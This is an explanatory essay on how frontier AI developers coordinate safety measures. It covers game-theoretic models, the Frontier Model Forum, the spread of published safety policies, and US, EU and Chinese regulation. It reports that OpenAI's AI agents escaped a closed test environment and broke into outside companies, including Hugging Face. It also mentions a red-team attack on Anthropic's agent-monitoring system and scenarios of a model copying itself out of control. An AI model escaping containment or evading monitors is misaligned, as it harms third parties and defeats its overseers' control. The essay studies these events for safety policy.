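# How AI developers coordinate safety measures against new threats

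## New threats and the choice between a shared and a separate response

Companies that build the most capable AI models compete for customers, staff and investment, but they face the same dangers. They coordinate on safety when one company's precautions depend on what its rivals do or promise to do. Some of this coordination is formal, such as a signed agreement to exchange warnings about attacks. Much of it is looser, as when one company publishes a rule for testing its models and others write something similar. When coordination fails, one company may take a precaution that no other adopts, or all of them may leave a danger unaddressed because none wants to take on the burden first.

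People in the field call these companies frontier developers. They include Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta, and xAI. A safeguard is any measure that makes a threat less likely or less harmful, such as a filter on a model's answers, a limit on who may use the model, a security control on the computers that hold it, or a halt in its development.

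### What makes a threat new

Most industries handle most dangers with established methods. A car maker that doubts a brake design can run a standard test, use parts that other makers have already proven, check the legal minimum and consult decades of accident records. A threat is new to an industry when there is no accepted test for whether a product poses it, no accepted safeguard against it, no regulation covering it, and no record of losses from which to judge how likely or harmful it is.

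AI developers have faced several new threats. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' published safety policies against 65 criteria, notes that setting a tolerable level of risk, then measuring and reducing the risk, may require methods that do not yet exist. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, presents its report on testing for dangerous abilities as a snapshot because the science is moving quickly.

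*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) found little regulation aimed at AI. The European Union has since passed its AI Act, which requires developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, reduce their risks and report on them (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). But a general duty to reduce risk does not specify which test or filter suits a new danger. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) contrasts AI with fields such as nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness, which built up trust and common procedures over decades of practice. On this argument, AI companies have to prepare before they have much incident data to learn from.

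Without tests, rules and records, the ordinary pressures towards safety weaken. Askell and colleagues name three: customers who prefer safe products, courts that award damages, and regulators. Customers cannot pay more for the safer model if they cannot tell which one it is. A regulator who cannot measure the risk may be too strict or too lax, and a company that overestimates the safety of its own product will unintentionally spend too little on precautions. Many of the people a model could harm are also neither customers nor users of the company that made it. Developers then have few sources of guidance other than each other.

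AI developers have had a standing body for coordinating safety measures since 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-supported non-profit, on July 26, 2023, as The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023) reported. In May 2024 the FMF announced that Amazon and Meta were joining. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three tasks, which are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science, and to help industry, governments, academics and civil society share information. Applicants must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record of safety, and intend to contribute. Each of the six companies has one person on the board, and xAI has none. Working groups deal with biological risk, cyber risk, the security of the models themselves and the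 companies' safety policies. The secretariat is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The FMF can make an agreement easier to reach, but its tasks do not include making rules for members or punishing them, and it has no evident means of enforcing an agreement.

### Four paths to a safeguard

Developers arrive at safeguards in four ways, including by agreement and by copying. An agreed measure is a safeguard that companies adopt under an explicit agreement with one another, such as the information-sharing agreement that FMF members signed in March 2025. A copied measure is one that a company publishes and others adopt without an agreement. Written safety policies spread at least partly in this way. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published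 or announced their own by November 2025.

Companies take parallel measures when they separately build similar safeguards against the same problem. For example, two developers might each find in their own tests that a model gives too much help with dangerous pathogens, and each build a filter without talking to the other. A firm-specific measure is one that a company designs for itself and others do not match. OpenAI's decision about its own training in the summer of 2026 began as a firm-specific measure, since it covered only OpenAI's work and did not wait for other companies to act. Its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training.

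Outsiders can find it hard to tell copied measures from parallel ones. Mengesha observes that three developers each tie stricter safeguards to rising levels of dangerous ability: Anthropic has its AI Safety Levels, OpenAI its High and Critical categories, and Google DeepMind its Critical Capability Levels. The developers may have imitated one another, or their teams may have reached similar answers because they had similar training and were working on the same problem. Publication dates help to settle such cases, but not always, because staff talk to one another and change employers. A measure can also move from one path to another, as when companies copy a practice for a year or two and then write it into an agreement.

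A company that copied a safeguard from another company can drop it when it becomes a nuisance, because it made that company no promise. If it had adopted the safeguard under an agreement, dropping it would mean breaking its word to someone who could object.

### The incentives, with two companies and some numbers

Whether a safeguard needs an agreement depends a good deal on who pays for it and who benefits. In the example below, two developers of equal size each decide whether to adopt a safeguard without knowing the other's decision. The numbers are invented units of value to one company, after costs, in three situations.

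| What happens | Free-riding game | Private-gain game | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies adopt | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| This company adopts alone | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Only the rival adopts | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Neither adopts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the free-riding game, each company that adopts the safeguard bears a cost of 3 and gives both companies a benefit of 2. The safeguard might be research that anyone can use to detect attacks, or a precaution against the sort of accident that would turn the public against the whole industry. If both companies adopt it, each receives a benefit of 4 at a cost of 3, for a net gain of 1. If only one adopts it, that company loses 1 and its rival gains 2.

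If its rival adopts, a company gets 1 by adopting and 2 by staying out. If the rival stays out, the company gets −1 by adopting and 0 by staying out. Staying out is better by 1 in both cases, so neither company adopts and both get 0, although each would get 1 if both adopted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help here, because a company that is certain its rival will adopt still does better by staying out. A penalty larger than 1 for staying out would make adopting the better choice. It could come from a regulator, an insurer, or a contract between the two companies.

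The private-gain game has the same cost and shared benefit, but adds a benefit of 2 that only the adopter receives. Business customers may pay more for a model that resists attack, or the safeguard may spare the company a lawsuit. Each company now does better by adopting, whether its rival adopts (3 against 2) or not (1 against 0), so each adopts for its own reasons and nobody needs an agreement. Any private gain above 1 would be enough, because the adopter already gets back 2 of the 3 it spends. Safeguards of this kind are likely to lead to copied and parallel measures. However, a lone adopter finishes with 1 against its rival's 2, so a company that cares mostly about its rank in the race might hold back. Askell and colleagues list an unwarranted focus on relative rather than absolute gains among the misconceptions that make cooperation harder.

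In the assurance game the safeguard works only if both companies have it. A filter against dangerous requests comes close to this if the person whom one model refuses can turn to an equally capable rival. The cost is still 3, and each company gains 4 if both adopt and nothing otherwise. Free-riding has no appeal, since a lone adopter produces no benefit to share. A company does best to adopt if its rival adopts (1 against 0) and to stay out if its rival stays out (0 against −3). Both outcomes are stable, and which of them comes about depends on what each expects of the other. If a company puts the probability that its rival will adopt at *p*, then adopting is worth

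*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−3) = 4*p* − 3,

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than three quarters.

That requires a good deal of trust in a competitor, which is why checking matters so much. An inspector who can confirm that the rival's safeguard is in place raises *p* directly. Early checking also reduces what a company stands to lose. If it can discover that its rival has done nothing after spending 1 instead of 3, adopting is worth 2*p* − 1, so *p* only has to be above one half. Coordination is harder when more developers are involved. Suppose that five developers must all adopt for the safeguard to work, and that one of them thinks each of the other four is 90% likely to do so, independently. The chance that all four adopt is then about 66%, below the three quarters needed without early checking. To reach that threshold, each would have to be a little over 93% likely to adopt.

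The difference between free-riding and assurance matters for calls to slow AI development. Axios describes developers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma over whether to slow down. But a company that sincerely says it would slow down if its rivals did is describing an assurance game, and better checks on whether rivals had slowed might be enough to persuade it to slow down. If it would secretly prefer to carry on while the others slowed, penalties would be needed.

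### Cooperation between developers as a collective action problem

Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, generalized this reasoning. Building a system responsibly takes money and time, and the company that arrives first may win customers, data, hardware and talent that latecomers cannot easily get. A company that cuts its safety work gains an advantage over its rivals, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. Once all have done so, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but their products are more dangerous. Every company would prefer that nobody had cut. Askell and colleagues ask why drug makers, who also care about speed to market, do not race to the bottom in this way. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have already raised minimum safety standards to a level that most people accept.

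They write the payoffs as letters. Let *a* be the value to a company of cooperating when the other also cooperates, *b* the value of cooperating alone, *c* the value of defecting while the other cooperates, and *d* the value when both defect. With *p* again as the probability that the other cooperates, a company does better to cooperate when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

The inequality implies that five factors make cooperation more attractive: a higher *p* (high trust), a higher *a* (shared upside), a higher *b*, meaning a company loses less when let down (low exposure), a lower *c* (low advantage), and a lower *d* (shared downside). In the free-riding game, *c* is 2 and exceeds *a*, so something has to reduce the advantage. In the assurance game, the obstacle is *b*, at −3, and early checking works by reducing exposure.

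The factors also affect one another. A company that is open about its work gives its rival reason to trust it. The rival is then more likely to cooperate, which makes cooperation safer for the first company. Distrust reinforces itself in the same way. The paper proposes four measures: correcting false beliefs about AI development, working together on research and engineering problems, opening more of development to outside oversight, and rewarding those who follow safety standards.

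None of this requires companies to stop competing, and Askell and colleagues note that a failure of cooperation can be good for the public. A price war, for example, is a collective action problem for sellers but lowers prices for buyers. Antitrust law exists to protect such competition, but Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of the law may deter companies from safety work that would benefit the public.

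The paper explicitly assumes that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage. It cites research in which latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's spending and mistakes, and it presents its analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. The 2019 paper is theoretical and contains no observations of how AI companies behaved when a new threat arrived.

### What the two-company games leave out

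Developers differ in size and position, which can change who acts. Suppose that a large developer would lose more than its rival from a public disaster, and so gains 4 where the other gains 2 each time either of them adopts the safeguard in the free-riding game. Adopting alone now gives the large developer 4 − 3 = 1, which is better than nothing, so it will adopt regardless of what the small one does. The small developer gains 2 without adopting. A safeguard can therefore come into use without any agreement, with the burden falling on the developer that has most to lose. Askell and colleagues expect the problem to be worst when the front-runners are close together, because a small cut in safety work can then change their ranking.

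The games also assume that everyone knows the payoffs. A company that thinks a threat is imaginary will value the shared benefit at 0. In the private-gain game, it will then see a cost of 3 against a private gain of only 2, and decline to cooperate. Its more cautious rival may notice this, expect no cooperation, and reconsider its own position. Askell and colleagues add that a company can defect unintentionally by failing to foresee the consequences of neglecting safety. Companies can also think their interests conflict more than they do, in which case accurate information may solve the problem without any change in the payoffs.

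Perhaps most important, the same companies deal with one another repeatedly. Suppose the free-riding game repeats, and each company adopts the safeguard for as long as the other does but stops for good if the other fails once. Cooperating then earns 1 in every round, while cheating earns 2 in one round and 0 afterwards. If the probability of a further round is always *q*, cooperating earns an expected total of 1/(1 − *q*), which exceeds 2 when *q* is above one half. Two self-interested companies can thus sustain a safeguard that neither would adopt if they met only once. This works only if each can see that the other has cheated and the next round comes soon enough to matter. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress in AI could make the situation resemble a single round, since one company might get so far ahead that later retaliation would not affect it.

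Developers can also adopt the same measure to different degrees. A developer can truthfully say it has tested a model whether the testing took a day or two months. If an agreement does not specify how much testing is required, the other developers cannot be sure whether anyone has broken it, and a threat to withdraw cooperation is much less effective.

### Imitation when nobody knows the right answer

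When a threat is new enough, companies cannot estimate even roughly how much a safeguard would help, but they still have to act. The sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) described how organisations behave in such situations in *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983. They noticed that, paradoxically, once a set of organisations has become a recognisable field, rational people who try to change their organisations make them more alike. They named three processes that produce this similarity. The first is coercion, which is pressure from those an organisation depends on, including the state. The second is imitation, in which organisations copy others when goals or techniques are uncertain. The third is the spread of professional norms, which happens when people with the same training and networks move between employers and bring the same idea of good practice with them.

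*Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells a case from the two sociologists' work in which all three appear. The New York public television station WNET relied partly on government funding, and when the Reagan administration cut that funding, the station had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. It also looked to other broadcasters and took advice from consultants who carried a few standard models from client to client. WNET had consisted of many small, autonomous departments but ended up organised much like any other broadcaster.

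Each process has a likely counterpart among AI developers. Laws such as the EU's AI Act impose the same duties on all of them, the FMF's working groups bring their specialists together, and a company facing an unfamiliar danger can read what its rivals have published about it. Imitation also offers what Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, describes as a protective shield, because if the measure fails, the person who chose it has only done what others would have done. When a test misses something, a safety manager is easier to defend for having used the usual test than for having invented a better one.

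For the same reason, a safeguard's popularity is weak evidence that it works. Beckert gives the example of American cities that adopted New York's "zero tolerance" policing in the 1990s although nobody could show that it had reduced crime. Copying is quick and saves the effort of working out a solution, but it also spreads the original's mistakes to everyone who copies it.

Beckert wrote to correct a one-sided reading of the theory. He mainly argues that the same pressures that make organisations alike can also make them more different. An organisational model that seems sensible to managers at one company may conflict with how managers at another see their company. Competition can push companies to copy the leader or, equally, to find a niche that nobody else occupies. An AI company might market itself as the careful one, or as the one whose models refuse fewer requests.

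The *International AI Safety Report 2025* finds that the published safety policies have common elements and a shared focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities and autonomous behaviour, but vary widely in scope and detail. On governance, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Anthropic 49%, OpenAI 35%, Microsoft 25% and Amazon 21%. This pattern could mean that companies copy the form of one another's policies but agree much less on the content. The study suggests other explanations, including that companies with less capable models face less outside pressure to be specific.

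### Why joint preparation for failure lacks funding

Most of the safeguards in these policies aim to prevent harm, while Mengesha is concerned with what happens when prevention fails. Developers have no shared vocabulary for failures that spread from one domain to another, no agreed order in which to alert one another, and no common knowledge of what each would do after detecting a threat. Mengesha calls this the coordination gap. One example is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but cannot improve itself any further. It is unclear how dangerous that would be, and existing policies contain no explicit trigger or procedure for it. Companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure would be discussing how to respond for the first time during the crisis.

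The explanation is again largely free-riding. Readiness benefits almost everyone a little, while the burden falls on the company that slows its work, narrows a release or keeps staff and equipment in reserve. Mengesha adds reasons beyond free-riding. A vague plan leaves a company room to bargain with regulators and competitors that a precise plan would remove. Precise triggers can also cause false alarms, which damage credibility. Without steady funding, monitoring declines into occasional checks that give no warning.

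Uncertainty about where the danger begins makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg on climate tipping points, in which groups of players had to contribute enough money to avert a collective loss. When the players did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and preferred the cooperative outcome. The games above suggest why. If a group knows that it needs exactly 100, and each member knows that the total will fall short without their share, the members are in an assurance game. If the necessary amount could be 50 or 150, each contribution changes the odds of success only slightly, and members are tempted to leave it to others. Developers who disagree about the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous are in much the same position, though laboratory players with small sums at stake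 are only a rough guide to how large companies behave.

As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and overlaps, run exercises, and revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents. Good plans could earn lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. Mengesha concedes that companies might file plans they have neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out, but argues that starting with an imperfect arrangement is better than waiting for a perfect one, because institutions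 need time to learn.

The reply is persuasive to the extent that the problem is assurance, because companies that would act if they expected others to act gain a great deal from seeing one another's plans. Disclosure does much less against free-riding, the problem Mengesha diagnoses, because a company that hopes others will pay for readiness can say so in its filing or file something vague. The proposal also includes a stronger measure, a bond that a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its own declared trigger was met. However, someone would have to rule on whether the trigger had been met, and that ruling would be open to dispute if the threat had no accepted test.

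## How written safety policies spread between companies

A frontier safety policy is a company's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and acting on the results. The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the group introduced it in 2023, and the first policy appeared that September. This was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated September 19. OpenAI (2023) introduced a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on December 18. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came next. METR first compared companies' policies in August 2024, when it covered three policies.

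Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", and it credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months. OpenAI's framework followed three months later, which is consistent with that claim, but METR's idea was open to everyone and OpenAI might have written a policy anyway. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) offers better evidence of influence. In its footnotes, OpenAI acknowledged that its new internal reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy had partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Meta had adopted its policy after OpenAI, so ideas also spread from later adopters to earlier ones. METR helps spread ideas by publishing example drafts and offering to advise companies, much as consultants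 once carried standard models from one American broadcaster to another.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments secured a promise from sixteen companies to publish policies of this kind, and four more companies joined later. Each company still decided what to put in its own policy. METR had counted twelve published policies by March 2025, and the total was still twelve in December: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, of the other eight signatories, IBM had only summarised its existing governance, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had published no safety framework.

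METR's November 2026 index lists policies and their versions but gives no new total. Since January 1, 2026, California has required every large frontier developer to publish a framework, so a new total would be a less reliable measure of how many companies adopt policies voluntarily.

### How a policy works, step by step

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets out a clear sequence of steps. Its rules on models that speed up AI research are a good example of this sequence.

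OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if it can measure the ability and identify a plausible path from it to severe harm. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Three areas meet these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI worries that self-improvement could accelerate research until staff can no longer identify and reduce new risks in time.

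Under OpenAI's thresholds, a model reaches "High" in self-improvement when it helps the company's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. It reaches "Critical" when it can do AI research on its own at a superhuman level, or when it leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months.

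A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can look less capable in tests than it is, and someone who steals the model or a clever user might get around the refusals. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, gives it the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Specialists call this kind of testing elicitation.

If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must add safeguards. Self-improvement abilities require security controls, and biological and cyber abilities also require protection against misuse before release. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees management's decisions. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would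 meet a Critical standard. It must also apply safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The safeguards a policy requires depend on tests of whether a model has crossed a threshold, and Anthropic has found these tests hard to interpret. In February 2026, it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. However, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Although it had determined that the model was below the threshold, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

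Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. A year later, the company disclosed in its own review that its latest round had finished three days late and that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also changed the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one had favoured frequency over thoroughness.

### What the twelve policies have in common

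METR compared the twelve policies on nine elements. All twelve describe protections for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Eleven cover securing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment and nine specify when the company tests its models. Eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to trying to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing.

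Incentives explain some of this pattern. Securing the weights also protects a company's most valuable trade secret, so it resembles the private-gain game, in which a company does better by adopting the safeguard whatever its rivals do. A halt in development burdens one company and benefits everyone. But elicitation is far less of a burden than a halt and is slightly rarer, so the burden on the company cannot be the whole explanation.

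METR recorded whether each policy contained an element, so its counts are little guide to how strong the commitments are. Meta promises to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack if the company cannot reduce the risk. METR puts NVIDIA under the same heading because NVIDIA mentions mechanisms to pause development "when necessary". xAI will deploy a model if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and is dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. The limit on dishonesty is lenient, but it is easier to check than a general promise to reduce risk to an acceptable level.

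G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, can rely on other developers' tests. If its model scores lower on public benchmarks than an outside model that is definitively below a threshold, G42 presumes its own model is too. This avoids repeating tests, but an error in the original test would carry over to G42.

The table compares the first three companies to publish safety policies. The Google DeepMind column draws on METR's excerpts from version 3.0 of the company's policy, and the other two draw on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's 2025 framework.

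| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | High and Critical levels for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement abilities | Critical Capability Levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
| Halting | Promises delay if it clearly leads the field, or if it falls short of rivals that all have strong safeguards | No release at High until safeguards suffice; development stops at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable |
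| Review | Outside reviewers must examine heavily redacted reports on models that can automate AI research | Internal panel advises and management decides | Internal governance body must approve the safety case before release |

Anthropic describes the outside reviewer's role in the most detail. A reviewer must have no financial interest in the company and may publish disagreements with it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, can also request a review. The company started trialling reviews before they were compulsory for any model, and METR published reviews of two of its risk assessments in 2026. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test its model Astra before deployment,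 according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stated that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). This provision is based on the idea of marginal risk, the danger that one company's model adds to what other models already pose.

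The assurance game partly justifies this clause, because in that game a safeguard achieves nothing if only one company has it. But the clause may also weaken the restraint it depends on, since a developer that expects OpenAI to relax its safeguards has less reason to keep its own.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. The previous edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with two lists. One contains the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do. The other contains measures the whole industry should take, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

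Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. This made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models on its own. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need government help.

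These reasons rested on a collective-action argument. If one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay under conditions that depend on its competitors. These promises apply once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If one competitor has a markedly better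 safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic commits to a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Anthropic's second condition, to match rivals if they all have strong protections, fits the assurance game. But Anthropic must have strong evidence that every relevant rival qualifies, and it admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell. If one competitor is careless or secretive, the promise to delay does not apply. In version 3.1, in April 2026, Anthropic stated more clearly, though, that it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

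The change is open to several objections. An unconditional promise gives rivals a reason to expect restraint, which can decide the outcome of an assurance game. A conditional promise gives them less assurance, and if every company waits for evidence about the others, none may act. Anthropic also had little direct evidence that acting alone was too burdensome. It reported that it had introduced its safeguards for ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, alone and with a reasonable burden, and its concern was about later levels that it had largely left undefined. In the change's favor, a company that expects to break a promise under pressure may do better to say so beforehand, because rivals and governments can then plan around what it will really do.

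The new wording is also harder to hold a company to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objected that the framework's safeguards sections set no required level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Anthropic's "strong argument" has a similar weakness unless someone outside the company judges it.

Competition cannot explain every loosening of a safety policy. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past its filters. That may be correct, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect.

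By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of its safety policy, five of them that year. Version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Before version 3.4, all staff with regular clearance received the fully unredacted risk reports. That version restricted them to a group of at least 200 employees.

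OpenAI's halting rule had its first real test in August 2026, when the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI had paused any work on the model that did not meet its stricter security requirements. On August 18, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring used about 20% extra computing power. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was one of the companies that OpenAI's agents had broken into. OpenAI said the breach was not the only reason for the new measures, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds from a document that dated largely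 from 2023.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, placed the model at Critical under the existing framework. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's protections at each stage, from isolated research environments to public release.

These events are some evidence against Anthropic's pessimism about acting alone. OpenAI accepted delays and a considerable computing cost without waiting for its competitors to do the same. But the pause covered only some of its work, OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough, and its agents had just caused a public scandal. A company under less pressure might have interpreted the same rule more loosely.

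### How law fixed the form

Legislators adopted the format the companies had developed. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that developers who do not sign must show compliance some other way. Signatories define risk tiers by the model's measurable abilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. They proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable.

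California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside assessors. They must describe how they use assessors, but this duty does not require them to undergo an audit. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, would also require large developers to publish and implement frameworks, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

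Both state laws leave developers to set their own thresholds. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for dangers such as existential threats. Both companies have written a second document for the law's purposes: Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI still bases its internal practice on its Preparedness Framework.

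Unlike the Seoul commitments, California's law legally requires developers to follow their published policies. This makes it harder for a company to abandon a promise quietly. It may also discourage ambitious promises, because a developer that promises less has fewer obligations to breach. Anthropic now describes many of its safety goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. The law gives other companies a reason to do the same, although Anthropic did not cite it as a motive.

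### Chinese developers

Chinese companies have mostly made joint pledges, and few have published detailed policies of their own. The Seoul signatories without a safety framework include three Chinese companies, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed separate commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which also called for closer assessment of misuse in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities without publishing the results.

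In July 2025, the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, released the nearest Chinese counterpart to the American policies. Their framework has "yellow lines", which call for stronger protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to limits on further development or release. They offered it as a model for developers to adopt.

Chinese law already requires providers of public-facing AI services that could shape public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. These assessments mainly cover content, discrimination and reliability. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add tests for catastrophic risks and make frontier safety policies compulsory. They describe governments elsewhere as reaching similar conclusions independently, but this is hard to establish because Anthropic's policy had been public for almost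 two years when the European code and the Shanghai framework appeared.

### Whether the policies converged in substance

The policies' rules on automated AI research allow a fairly direct test of how policies spread, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all treat it as a danger and none could take a definition from another industry. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress reaches twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. OpenAI sets its Critical level at a fivefold acceleration compared with 2024. A model could therefore reach Anthropic's threshold well before OpenAI's Critical level, although OpenAI's High level starts much lower.

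The policies differ even more in what they require once a threshold is reached. OpenAI must stop development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold is lower than Critical, but its obligation is weaker. It must publish a risk report, with outside review if it redacts the report heavily, and its promise to delay depends on its competitors. Google DeepMind recommends the fourth of its security levels for full automation but adds that the frontier AI field as a whole must take this on.

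The claim that the policies converged more in form than in substance largely holds for thresholds and halting, but it fits less well elsewhere. METR found that companies most often cover the threats of biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and Anthropic reports that some other developers have built filters against biological misuse similar to its own. The leading companies' policies have also become more alike in how they allow for competition. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them, and Anthropic no longer promises to halt regardless of what others do. The Google DeepMind policy that METR quotes lets the company judge its security adequate if it matches the protection of other models with similar abilities.

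## Safeguards against misuse for biological weapons

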